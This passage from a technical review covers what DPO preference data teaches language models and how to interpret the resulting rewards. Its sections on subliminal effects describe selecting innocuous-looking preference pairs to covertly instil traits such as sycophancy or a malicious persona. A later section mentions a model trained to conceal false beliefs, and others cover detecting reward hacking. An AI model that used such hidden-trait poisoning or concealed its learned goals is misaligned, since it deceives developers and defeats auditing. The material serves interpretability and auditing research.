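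### Removing a concept from the reward

If the description is right, removing a concept from the training signal should keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues first tried this with habits they had planted in about 5 per cent of the pairs, such as working the word "goblin" into explanations. Most of their methods greatly reduced these habits. They then tried it with habits that models learn from the original Dolci data.

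Reward shaping works like Park's correction for length. It adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \lambda (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

For safety, s measures how strongly the model's internal state represents refusal while it processes the answer, and λ is negative. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, and less from the reverse.

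Filtering drops the 5 per cent of pairs in which the rejected answer looks most like a refusal relative to the chosen answer. Steering shifts the model's internal state along a refusal direction during training, which changes how much of the preference remains to be learned. The table gives safety scores for the best setting of each method. Tülu 3 70B was trained on a different preference dataset, and its steering score comes from a variant that steers on the rejected answers instead of the chosen ones.

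| Model | Before DPO | DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.917 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.904 | 0.815 | 0.851 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.911 | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.917 | 0.957 |

Filtering provides the clearest evidence about the cause. Dropping one pair in twenty reversed 85 per cent of the decline in the Llama model and all of it in the other three, so the refusal pairs must have caused much of the decline. Reward shaping produced higher scores, but the Llama model then complied with only 84.4 per cent of harmless requests, fewer than before DPO. The filtered model complied with 96 per cent.

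A fourth method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training prompt an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction, which is absent in later use. This worked on planted habits but did not consistently improve safety, and the researchers dropped it from the safety experiments.

The independence assumption failed for formatting. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time, the other formats usually decreased too. A simple classifier trained to recognise a single format acted more like a general detector of decorated text. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder splits bold type into several features for different contexts.

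The countermeasures also did little against the four narrow habits, and only the reduction in broken links was statistically reliable. Removing 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web links undid only 15 per cent of the increase in broken links. A pattern in the data can therefore predict a habit correctly even when the pairs that show the pattern account for little of the habit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such habits are tied to other things the model learns. They found many more examples of the fan fiction in Olmo's supervised training data, so DPO may have strengthened a tendency that was already there. Blank and colleagues found that a form of sycophancy can spread even through pairs that never openly show it.

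Training can change a habit even when few pairs in the dataset involve it. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to encourage a poetic tone in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4 per cent of the dataset, the model's creative writing became more metaphorical while its other answers stayed almost the same. They had a clean internal direction for "poetic", which they may have lacked for the other habits.

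### Readable features in other preference datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had already used sparse autoencoders to describe preference data, including Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena. They trained an autoencoder on the difference between the text embeddings of the two answers in each pair. It has only 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then used a regression that controlled for length to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

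The same behaviour could have opposite effects in different datasets. Among Anthropic's annotators, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and the winning answer was often the unsafe one. An explicit reward model trained on the Arena data was right on only 8.9 per cent of RewardBench 2's safety tasks, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, the safety score rose to 46.2 per cent and performance on everything else stayed about the same.

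An accurate description of what annotators preferred can still suggest the wrong reason for their preference. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and people disliked the digression. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could nevertheless penalise the subject where it is relevant.

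Movva and colleagues predict which answer people chose, whereas Bhalla and colleagues predict how a model changes. Movva's work does not involve DPO, and the features it identifies are correlated with people's choices but may not cause them. Still, both projects produce lists of features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a forerunner of Movva's paper, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in datasets whose designers wanted to capture qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* extends the approach to AI judges, like the one that labelled nearly half of Dolci.

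Dolci's list is much longer. The global pipeline has more than 400,000 combinations of 814 feature groups and 512 topics to check, and many of the notable ones apply only in a particular context. The preference can be described, but not by a single quality. "Helpfulness" would cover the greater willingness to answer harmless questions but not the invented links, and much of what changed went in the opposite direction from "harmlessness".

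### From the average to a single answer

Even a complete list would not explain why a particular answer has the reward it does. Suppose answers with tables win 60 per cent of comparisons. In a topic with 400 such pairs, the observed share will usually be within 5 points of 60 per cent, so the average is easy to predict. But if we predict that the answer with the table will win each pair, we will be wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

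For each pair of answers, the readable features used by Movva and colleagues give a probability that the first answer wins. When one pair the first answer won and one it lost were picked at random, this probability was higher for the pair it won 67.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 76.6%. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and even the reward model was often wrong about individual pairs. Movva and colleagues had also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

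The implicit reward can vary just as widely among answers that share a feature. In the earlier example, the share of answers with tables rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Suppose there are two such answers, each with a probability of 10 per cent under the reference model, and training raises one to 58 per cent and lowers the other to 2. The average ratio of trained to reference probability is still 3, but at β = 0.1 the first answer has a reward of 0.18 and the second a reward of −0.16. The model has learned to favour tables on this prompt, even though the reward for one of the two answers with tables is negative.

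To test whether the features explain individual rewards, researchers would have to compute the log ratio for answers the model had not trained on, predict it from the features, and report how much of the variation among answers to the same prompt the features account for. The R² of 0.9 measures agreement across groups of features, so it could be that high even if the features explained little of that variation.

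## Ordinary preference pairs that teach an unrelated trait

Feature-based audits could predict much of what Dolci taught because its chosen and rejected answers differed in ways that people can name, such as tables and refusals. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) assembled datasets whose effects are much harder to see. They selected pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, without changing the text or labels, so that a model trained on them with DPO would start mentioning a certain animal or answering in another language. None of the selected pairs mentioned that animal or contained text in that language.

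This is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer from the labels what the reward measures. The trained reward may favour owls even if every chosen answer in such a dataset is the more helpful one and the reward ranks every pair correctly.

Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The owl-loving model wrote the training data in that experiment, whereas Aden-Ali and colleagues used existing answers.

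### The selection score is a reward margin

Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt, an instruction that a language model reads before the user's message. For owls, the prompt tells the model that it loves them and brings them up in everything it writes. A language model then scores each preference pair by how much this prompt, s, strengthens its preference for the chosen answer:

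$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the model finds the chosen answer four times as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt and five times as probable with it. The score is ln 5 − ln 4, or 0.22. Grouping the same four terms by answer gives

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

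This difference multiplied by β is DPO's reward margin, where the policy is the model with the system prompt and the reference model is the same model without it. Selection therefore keeps the pairs whose existing labels agree most strongly with the implicit reward of an owl-loving model. At β = 0.1, the margin in the example is 0.022, which gives the chosen answer a 50.6 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference too slight to notice in a single pair.

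If the labels followed this reward exactly, ideal DPO training would reproduce the effect of the system prompt. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), which here is π(y | x) · π(y | x, s)/π(y | x) = π(y | x, s). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves a similar result for training that uses the scores as soft labels. The actual method is cruder. It adjusts the scores for length, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains on their original labels.

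### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by log-linearity, the hypothesis that a model's log probability for an answer is roughly the inner product of two vectors. One depends only on the system prompt and the other only on the user's prompt and the answer:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x,y) \rangle$$

A model's log probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and answer. Log-linearity means that a list of about 10,000 numbers for each row and each column is enough to reconstruct most of the table. In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, cites measurements that support this across a range of modern models. Untrained networks lack this structure, which develops during pretraining.

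With ∅ for the absence of a system prompt, the selection score becomes

$$w \approx \big\langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

The left vector is the "owl direction", and the right vector represents the difference between the two answers. Even if two answers about household budgets have nothing to do with owls, their difference will almost always point slightly towards or away from the owl direction.

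In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of notes on Shetty's lecture, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that training leaves the vectors ψ nearly unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅), the vector for the model without a system prompt, in the direction that the training examples share. If that direction is close to the owl direction, the model behaves as though it had received the owl prompt.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A typical vector extends only 0.01 towards or away from the owl direction. The tenth that extend furthest towards it average 0.0175. Adding up vectors from this top tenth gives the following:

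| Pairs added together | Length along the owl direction | Length in all other directions combined | Cosine with the owl direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 selected pair | 0.0175 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 selected pairs | 18 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 25,000 selected pairs | 440 | 158 | 0.94 |
| 25,000 random pairs | Typically within 2 of zero | 158 | About 0 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the sum points exactly in the owl direction. The owl components of the selected pairs all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The other components mostly cancel, so their combined length grows only with the square root of that number.

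In real data, the other components don't fully cancel. If most chosen answers are longer, for example, those differences also add up, and the model learns to write longer answers as well as to mention owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on supervised fine-tuning datasets, because their examples are less diverse than preference pairs and tend to share some other direction.

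Shetty also states a theorem about the reward. It assumes that log-linearity roughly holds, that the vectors ψ stay fixed and that the selecting model is close to the reference model. Under these assumptions, after nearly optimal DPO training on the selected pairs, the trained model's reward margins correlate with the margins that the system prompt would have produced. Because this is only a correlation, the reward could also reflect other things, including whatever the original judges cared about.

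### The experiments on animals and languages

Aden-Ali's team took pairs from Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training assistants, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and kept the top-scoring tenth. For the animal experiments, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal, and for the language experiments, they used only English text. They then trained models on the selected pairs and asked them ten general-knowledge questions 100 times each, with no system prompt.

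The trained models showed the intended preferences, and some answered in a language that was not in the data. In one of Shetty's examples, a trained model giving advice on personal budgets compares large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* also reports that the same selected pairs work on models with different architectures. Hu and colleagues confirmed this for another trait, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). Pairs they selected with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model increased sycophancy in that model and in four others, including a Llama and a Qwen model. Traits transfer between different models much less easily through number sequences. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference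 for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, but the Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

Log-linearity would explain the transfer if different models represent prompts and answers by similar vectors ψ. But the pairs may also be more related to the trait than they look, because removing every pair that contains the word "owl" leaves in pairs about forests or birds of prey. Feng and colleagues studied a different dataset, in which a model with a preference for Catholicism had answered ordinary questions. After a filter had removed the visible references, about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new answers and used a stricter filter, the trained model named Catholicism about half as often. A similar check on the owl pairs would show how much of the effect depends on related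 words.

### Adapter rank and the value of β

The training method also affects whether the selected pairs teach the trait. Feng and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and pairs from several preference datasets, comparing full fine-tuning with adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix, so a lower rank restricts training more.

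Wherever the owl preference transferred at all, models trained with low-rank adapters acquired it more strongly than fully fine-tuned models, although one might expect restricted training to teach fewer side effects. Among the adapters, the effect weakened slightly as rank increased on some datasets and stayed roughly level on others. The group's preliminary runs had shown more transfer at higher ranks, so the differences among adapters are uncertain. The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning is much clearer for number sequences. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving model, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent after full fine-tuning.

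A larger β, which also restricts training, strengthened the owl preference. On pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, the models barely acquired the preference at β = 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it at every rank. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to a model, and that restricted training favours simple changes over fitting each pair separately.

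These results further weaken the link between the labels and what the reward means. The same labelled pairs can produce a reward that favours owls or one that hardly does, depending on a setting that annotators don't see.

### Pairs that nobody selected for a trait

This could matter even if nobody selects the pairs on purpose. In the calculation above, 25,000 random pairs have almost no net owl component, but pairs can share a direction for other reasons, for instance because the same two models wrote all of them.

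Blank and colleagues found that ordinary preference pairs in the Dolci dataset taught Olmo 3 7B to abandon correct answers when a user objected. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. Only 11 of Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving up a right answer. Chosen answers were also no more likely than rejected ones to endorse the user's views.

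Logit-linear selection was little help in finding which pairs caused the sycophancy. Among Dolci's pairs from the large and small Qwen models, training on the 25,000 that scored highest for sycophancy raised it by less than 3 percentage points more than training on a random 25,000 did. The same selection worked on Tulu 2.5. Blank and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy signal is spread throughout the Qwen pairs. If all the pairs increase sycophancy by similar amounts, selecting or removing the highest-scoring ones makes little difference. Removing 60,000 pairs that another method flagged as suspicious also left sycophancy about the same.

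Human raters might leave a similar trace, since people from one country may share habits of judgement linked to their opinions. In a small experiment, researchers tested this by using DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRISM ratings. Each copy was trained on about 600 pairs from conversations on neutral subjects, rated by people from one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The researchers then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with those of each country's population.

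The models did not reliably take on the opinions of their raters' countries. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the other countries, by 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All four differences were within the margin of error. The American and British models differed a little in style, for example in how often they used colons, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

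This is weak evidence that raters' opinions never transfer, because the model was very small and there were only 600 pairs. Even if every pair had leaned towards a national direction as strongly as the selected pairs lean towards owls in the calculation, their sum would have had a cosine of only about 0.4 with that direction. A larger dataset from a single group of raters would be a better test.

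### Recovering the trait in words

Hu and colleagues address the problem more directly with SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which searches for a system prompt that explains the labels. It keeps the model frozen and changes only the prompt to minimise the DPO loss. Since every system prompt defines an implicit reward, as in the selection score, SALVE in effect looks for the instruction whose reward best fits the pairs.

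Searching through all possible sentences is impractical, so SALVE begins with a "soft prompt", a series of 256 vectors that take the place of words and that ordinary training can adjust. It then prompts the model to output its system prompt. The reply is often generic, such as a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the reply one sentence at a time. By default, it samples 64 candidate next sentences in each round, measures how well the prompt so far fits a batch of training examples, and continues from the best four.

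In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the method recovered a prompt that named the animal the teacher model had been told to love. Seven established prompt optimization methods that don't ask the model to put a soft prompt into words never recovered the animal's name.

With preference pairs, Hu and colleagues tested sycophancy and a malicious persona instead of animals or languages. For each trait, they used OLMo 2 1B to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models on each set, and did the same with random pairs as a control. A language model then read each prompt that SALVE recovered and made five predictions about how training on the pairs would change a model's behaviour. A second language model judged whether any prediction matched the trait.

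For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt from which the auditor usually identified the trait. The prompts from random pairs were almost always generic, and the auditor's success rates with them were near zero. The random pairs serve as a control because an auditor with five guesses might name a common flaw such as sycophancy by luck.

Someone reading the pairs would therefore not see the trait, but it could still be recovered from them. The recovered descriptions are not entirely reliable, though. In one prompt for sycophancy, the speaker promises only compliments, then claims to be very judgmental about carbohydrates. A developer who didn't already know the trait would have to work out which part to believe, and which of the three runs to trust. Training a model on the pairs and testing it for each suspected behaviour would help them decide.

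Hu and colleagues also studied only datasets that they or others had built to teach a hidden trait, usually one that a single system prompt described. They note that training can teach far more than a prompt can express, so a prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. The sycophancy that Dolci teaches would be a harder test, because no system prompt produced it and the same pairs also teach formatting, compliance and many narrower habits.

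## Reading the log ratio between two finished models

SALVE requires the preference pairs, which many developers don't publish, but a log ratio can be computed from two models alone. If both models give every answer some probability, the log ratio is an implicit reward for which the second model is the best policy, with the first as its reference model, however their developers trained them. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what one model favours compared with another using only their probabilities or answers.

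### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, treated the log ratio between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained base as a record of what fine-tuning had added. They then transferred it to a larger model:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(y \mid x) + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

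They called this emulated fine-tuning, because it approximates the result of fine-tuning the large model itself. In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities here are invented:

| Answer | Small base model | Small tuned model | Ratio | Large base model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 60% | 10% |
| Paris | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 30% | 67.5% |
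| New York | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 10% | 22.5% |

The small tuned model has learned that the answer should be a place, but not which place. Its log ratio is the same for the right city and the wrong one, so it would be useless as a truthfulness score. The combined model's preference for Paris therefore comes entirely from the large base model.

The experiments showed a similar division. Mitchell and colleagues combined small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 512 prompts. Pairing a small model's log ratio with a large base model gave nearly 70 per cent of the factuality gain from using the large fine-tuned model. Pairing a large model's log ratio with a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. Much of the factual knowledge was evidently in the base model's probabilities, which the log ratio divides out.

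"Helpfulness" here means GPT-4's estimate of the chance that a critical user would be satisfied. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although GPT-4 was right in 77 per cent of the disagreements the team checked. Most of these models had learned from example conversations rather than preference pairs. The log ratio can reflect factuality if the labels reward it, as apparently happened when Tian and colleagues trained models on pairs ranked by accuracy.

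Mitchell and colleagues noticed that ratios can become extremely large for improbable tokens, whose probabilities a model may estimate badly. Restricting the large model's correction to more probable tokens made little difference to the answers. The best setting lowered factual errors per prompt from 0.300 to 0.289. The problem is much worse when someone ranks a whole vocabulary by log ratio.

### A score that discounts improbable tokens

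Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, wanted such a ranking. They treated every token as a possible answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and asked which tokens one model favoured most over another. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and their log ratios can dwarf those of sensible answers. To prevent this, the team weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR) is

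$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

| Token | p | q | Log ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible answer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| Another sensible answer | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.1 | −0.22 |
| A scrap of computer code | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 18.4 | 0.000000000009 |

The code has by far the highest log ratio, but the second model would produce it about once in a trillion attempts, and its MWLR is practically zero.

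The weighting also makes MWLR a measure of how visibly the two models differ. If one answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, both have a log ratio of 0.69, but their MWLR scores are 0.02 and 0.21. Unlike DPO's reward margins, differences in MWLR cannot be converted into the probability that a judge would prefer one answer to another.

To validate the score, Christian and colleagues planted a set of values in a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by fine-tuning it to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine prompts kept out of training, the model always answered with one of these words. They compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the new model and the original. When the test used the same chat format as the training, four of the eight, including MWLR,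 put all ten words in their top ten. When the format differed, MWLR tied for first place with a score weighted by the new model's probability alone. The team preferred MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

This was a fairly easy test for a score that detects visible differences, because 50 passes through the training data had made the planted words the model's usual answers. It shows that MWLR can detect a strong change in values, but leaves open whether it would detect a faint one.

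### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues then compared Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models. They used a distinction from psychology between agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). They mainly compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. A positive score means Llama gave the token a higher probability than Gemma did.

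| Token | Rank out of 85,517 | MWLR |
|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 1 | 0.504 |
| "That" | 2 | 0.295 |
| "Un" | 3 | 0.143 |
| "Friend" | 6 | 0.061 |
| "Love" | 85,516 | −0.386 |
| "**" | 85,517 | −0.506 |

The tokens at the extremes fit the distinction between agency and communion well, except for the lowest, a pair of asterisks. These mark the start of bold type, so the largest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. A model that opens with asterisks gives its word after them, so a score for the first token misses that word. Some tokens on Llama's side don't fit either. "Friend" belongs with communion, and "Har", in seventh place, could be the start of "Harmony", which the paper also counts as communion.

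"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The pairings are not 21 independent tests, because models in one family share much of their training and all the comparisons used the same question. In broader analyses, the team ranked words about agency and communion as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did as answers about the best thing, and lower as answers about the worst. If Llama simply used those words more often, it would have ranked them higher in both cases.

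Neither Llama nor Gemma began as a copy of the other, so their log ratio reflects every difference in how Meta and Google built them. It can't show that Llama's judges preferred freedom and Gemma's preferred love. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by log probability and found the same pattern in the pretrained versions of the two models, which had seen no preference labels. The difference therefore began in pretraining, although later training may have added to it.

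DPO's own log ratio is less prone to this mistake. If the reference model is already biased towards "Freedom" and training doesn't change that bias, dividing by the reference model's probability removes it. The bias returns if someone computes the ratio with an unrelated model because the original reference model isn't available.

An explicit reward model's score isn't divided by a reference model's probabilities, but it can still carry values from the model its developers started with. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama and Gemma models, using identical preferences and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two in agency and communion narrowed early in training but didn't close. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them close together, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

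### What improbable tokens can reveal

Discounting improbable tokens also discards information. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for small changes that recur across many texts. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts, their method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token makes the list. Tokens that fine-tuning boosts almost everywhere therefore rank highest, even if they remain too improbable for the model to write, while a single large boost that happens by accident counts for little.

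They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, and then to conceal them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list, and the model had learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them. The programming language "Kotlin" was also near the top, but the model had learned that reward models penalise a certain kind of Kotlin code. The list therefore shows the topic of a belief but not whether the model treats it as good or bad. To find that out, somebody would have to write answers with and without that feature and compare their scores.

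### Rebuilding a reward from two models' answers

Scores for single tokens say little about the qualities of a whole answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a separate network to reproduce the log ratio, then look for features inside it. Their method needs only samples of text from an aligned model and from the baseline model it came from. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the aligned model with four from the baseline, and the new network, R, learns to pick out the aligned one:

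$$P(y_i \text{ is the aligned answer}) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} \exp R(x,y_j)}$$

If R is 3 for the aligned answer and 1 for each of the others, this probability is 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The reason this recovers the log ratio is Bayes' rule. An answer that the aligned model is ten times as likely to write as the baseline deserves ten times the weight of one that both write equally often. The network therefore does best when exp(R) is proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities, which means that

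$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x)} + f(x)$$

The log ratio between two finished models is DPO's implicit reward with β set to 1, including the unknown offset that DPO's reward has for each prompt. With one baseline answer instead of four, the training would be ordinary Bradley-Terry training in which the aligned model's answer always wins. As with the Qwen pairs in Dolci, the labels record only which model wrote the answer, and the network can use any feature that identifies that model.

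To test whether a known reward could be recovered, Beigi and colleagues aligned a Llama 2 model using each of five existing explicit reward models, then rebuilt each reward from the answers. The rank correlation between the rebuilt and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ordered 84 to 88 per cent of pairs the same way. When the team trained new models with the rebuilt rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original aligned models in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, so the new and original models behaved almost alike.

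The rebuilt network ends in a linear layer, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the state just before that layer can divide the reward among features:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here f_i is how active feature i is in the answer, and ω_i is a fixed weight that shows how much the feature raises or lowers the reward. Beigi and colleagues used this to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers wanted. They collected known examples of hacking and flagged every feature whose contribution to the reward was unusually high in those examples. Suppose a feature normally contributes 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but contributes 0.25 on hacked answers. It would be flagged, because 0.25 is three standard deviations above normal and the cut-off is two.

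The method flagged 22 features for answers padded to raise their reward, with labels such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. It flagged 19 for excessive refusals, including refusal templates and hedging. The method then used the flagged features' total contribution to detect hacked answers. The table gives the chance that each detection score ranks a random hacked answer above a random normal one.

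| Kind of hacking | The training reward | A simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an artificial reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These are good results, but precision averaged over possible cut-offs was closer to 80 per cent, so the paper's headline figure of more than 90 per cent is too high as a general description.

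A more important restriction is that the method needs about 100 to 500 known examples of each kind of hacking, so it can describe how a model pads its answers only after somebody has noticed the padding. It would not have flagged the broken links that models learned from Dolci unless somebody had already collected examples of them.

### Explicit rewards as sums of features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the features into an explicit reward model. Their model, SARM, feeds the output of the first half of a Llama model into a sparse autoencoder's encoder. A linear layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of the features' activities. The breakdown into features is exact because the score is this sum.

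GPT-4o labelled each feature based on texts in which it was active. The "ethical considerations" feature has a weight of +0.000706, and the feature for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877. If their activations in an answer were 10 and 5, they would contribute 0.0071 and −0.0044 to its reward, for a total of 0.0027.

A DPO reward has no such weights. It is a sum over tokens, and each token's log probability depends on the model's internal state h and the token's vector u in the following way:

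$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \langle h_t, u_{y_t} \rangle - \log \sum_v \exp \langle h_t, u_v \rangle$$

Suppose a feature in h makes polite words more likely. It raises this number if the next token is "please" and may lower it if the next token is "no". The size of the effect also depends on every other token in the vocabulary, through the second term, and the reference model has its own state. The feature therefore has no fixed value in the reward. At most, a DPO reward can be split into one part per token position, and even those parts don't reliably show which words account for the reward.

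Making SARM interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. A version with about four billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model twice its size. Replacing its trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a single feature linked to safety, rewards rose for good answers to safety prompts and stayed about the same for other answers. Developers may not need a new model for this kind of intervention, since *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features in existing reward models without retraining them.

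The feature labels are less reliable than the model's breakdown of its score. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock invitation to ask further questions. If the feature partly rewards such closing lines, the breakdown is still exact, but the word "ethical" is misleading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

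### Explaining the rebuilt reward and explaining the original

IR³ achieves the linear form that SARM has by design only by replacing the log ratio with another network. Beigi and colleagues say that this substitute need not match the original reward exactly, provided it explains how the model's behaviour changed. That is enough for some kinds of auditing, but not to show what the original reward measured, because two rewards can score most answers similarly based on different features of those answers.

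Suppose the original reward favours answers that cite evidence, and such answers are usually long. A rebuilt reward based on length could order most pairs correctly, but its most important feature would be "verbosity", and a developer would wrongly conclude that the original had a length bias. The mistake would show only in pairs where a short answer cites evidence and a long one doesn't, and these could easily be among the one in seven pairs that IR³ orders differently from the known reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) rebuild rewards by concentrating on the pairs that a reconstruction gets wrong or scores almost equally, which should help as long as the data contain such pairs.

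Changing the model's behaviour through the features doesn't settle the matter either. When Beigi and colleagues retrained a model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and it refused harmful ones slightly more often. The features labelled as refusals evidently respond to refusals, but a penalty on unnecessary refusals would reduce them whatever their cause.

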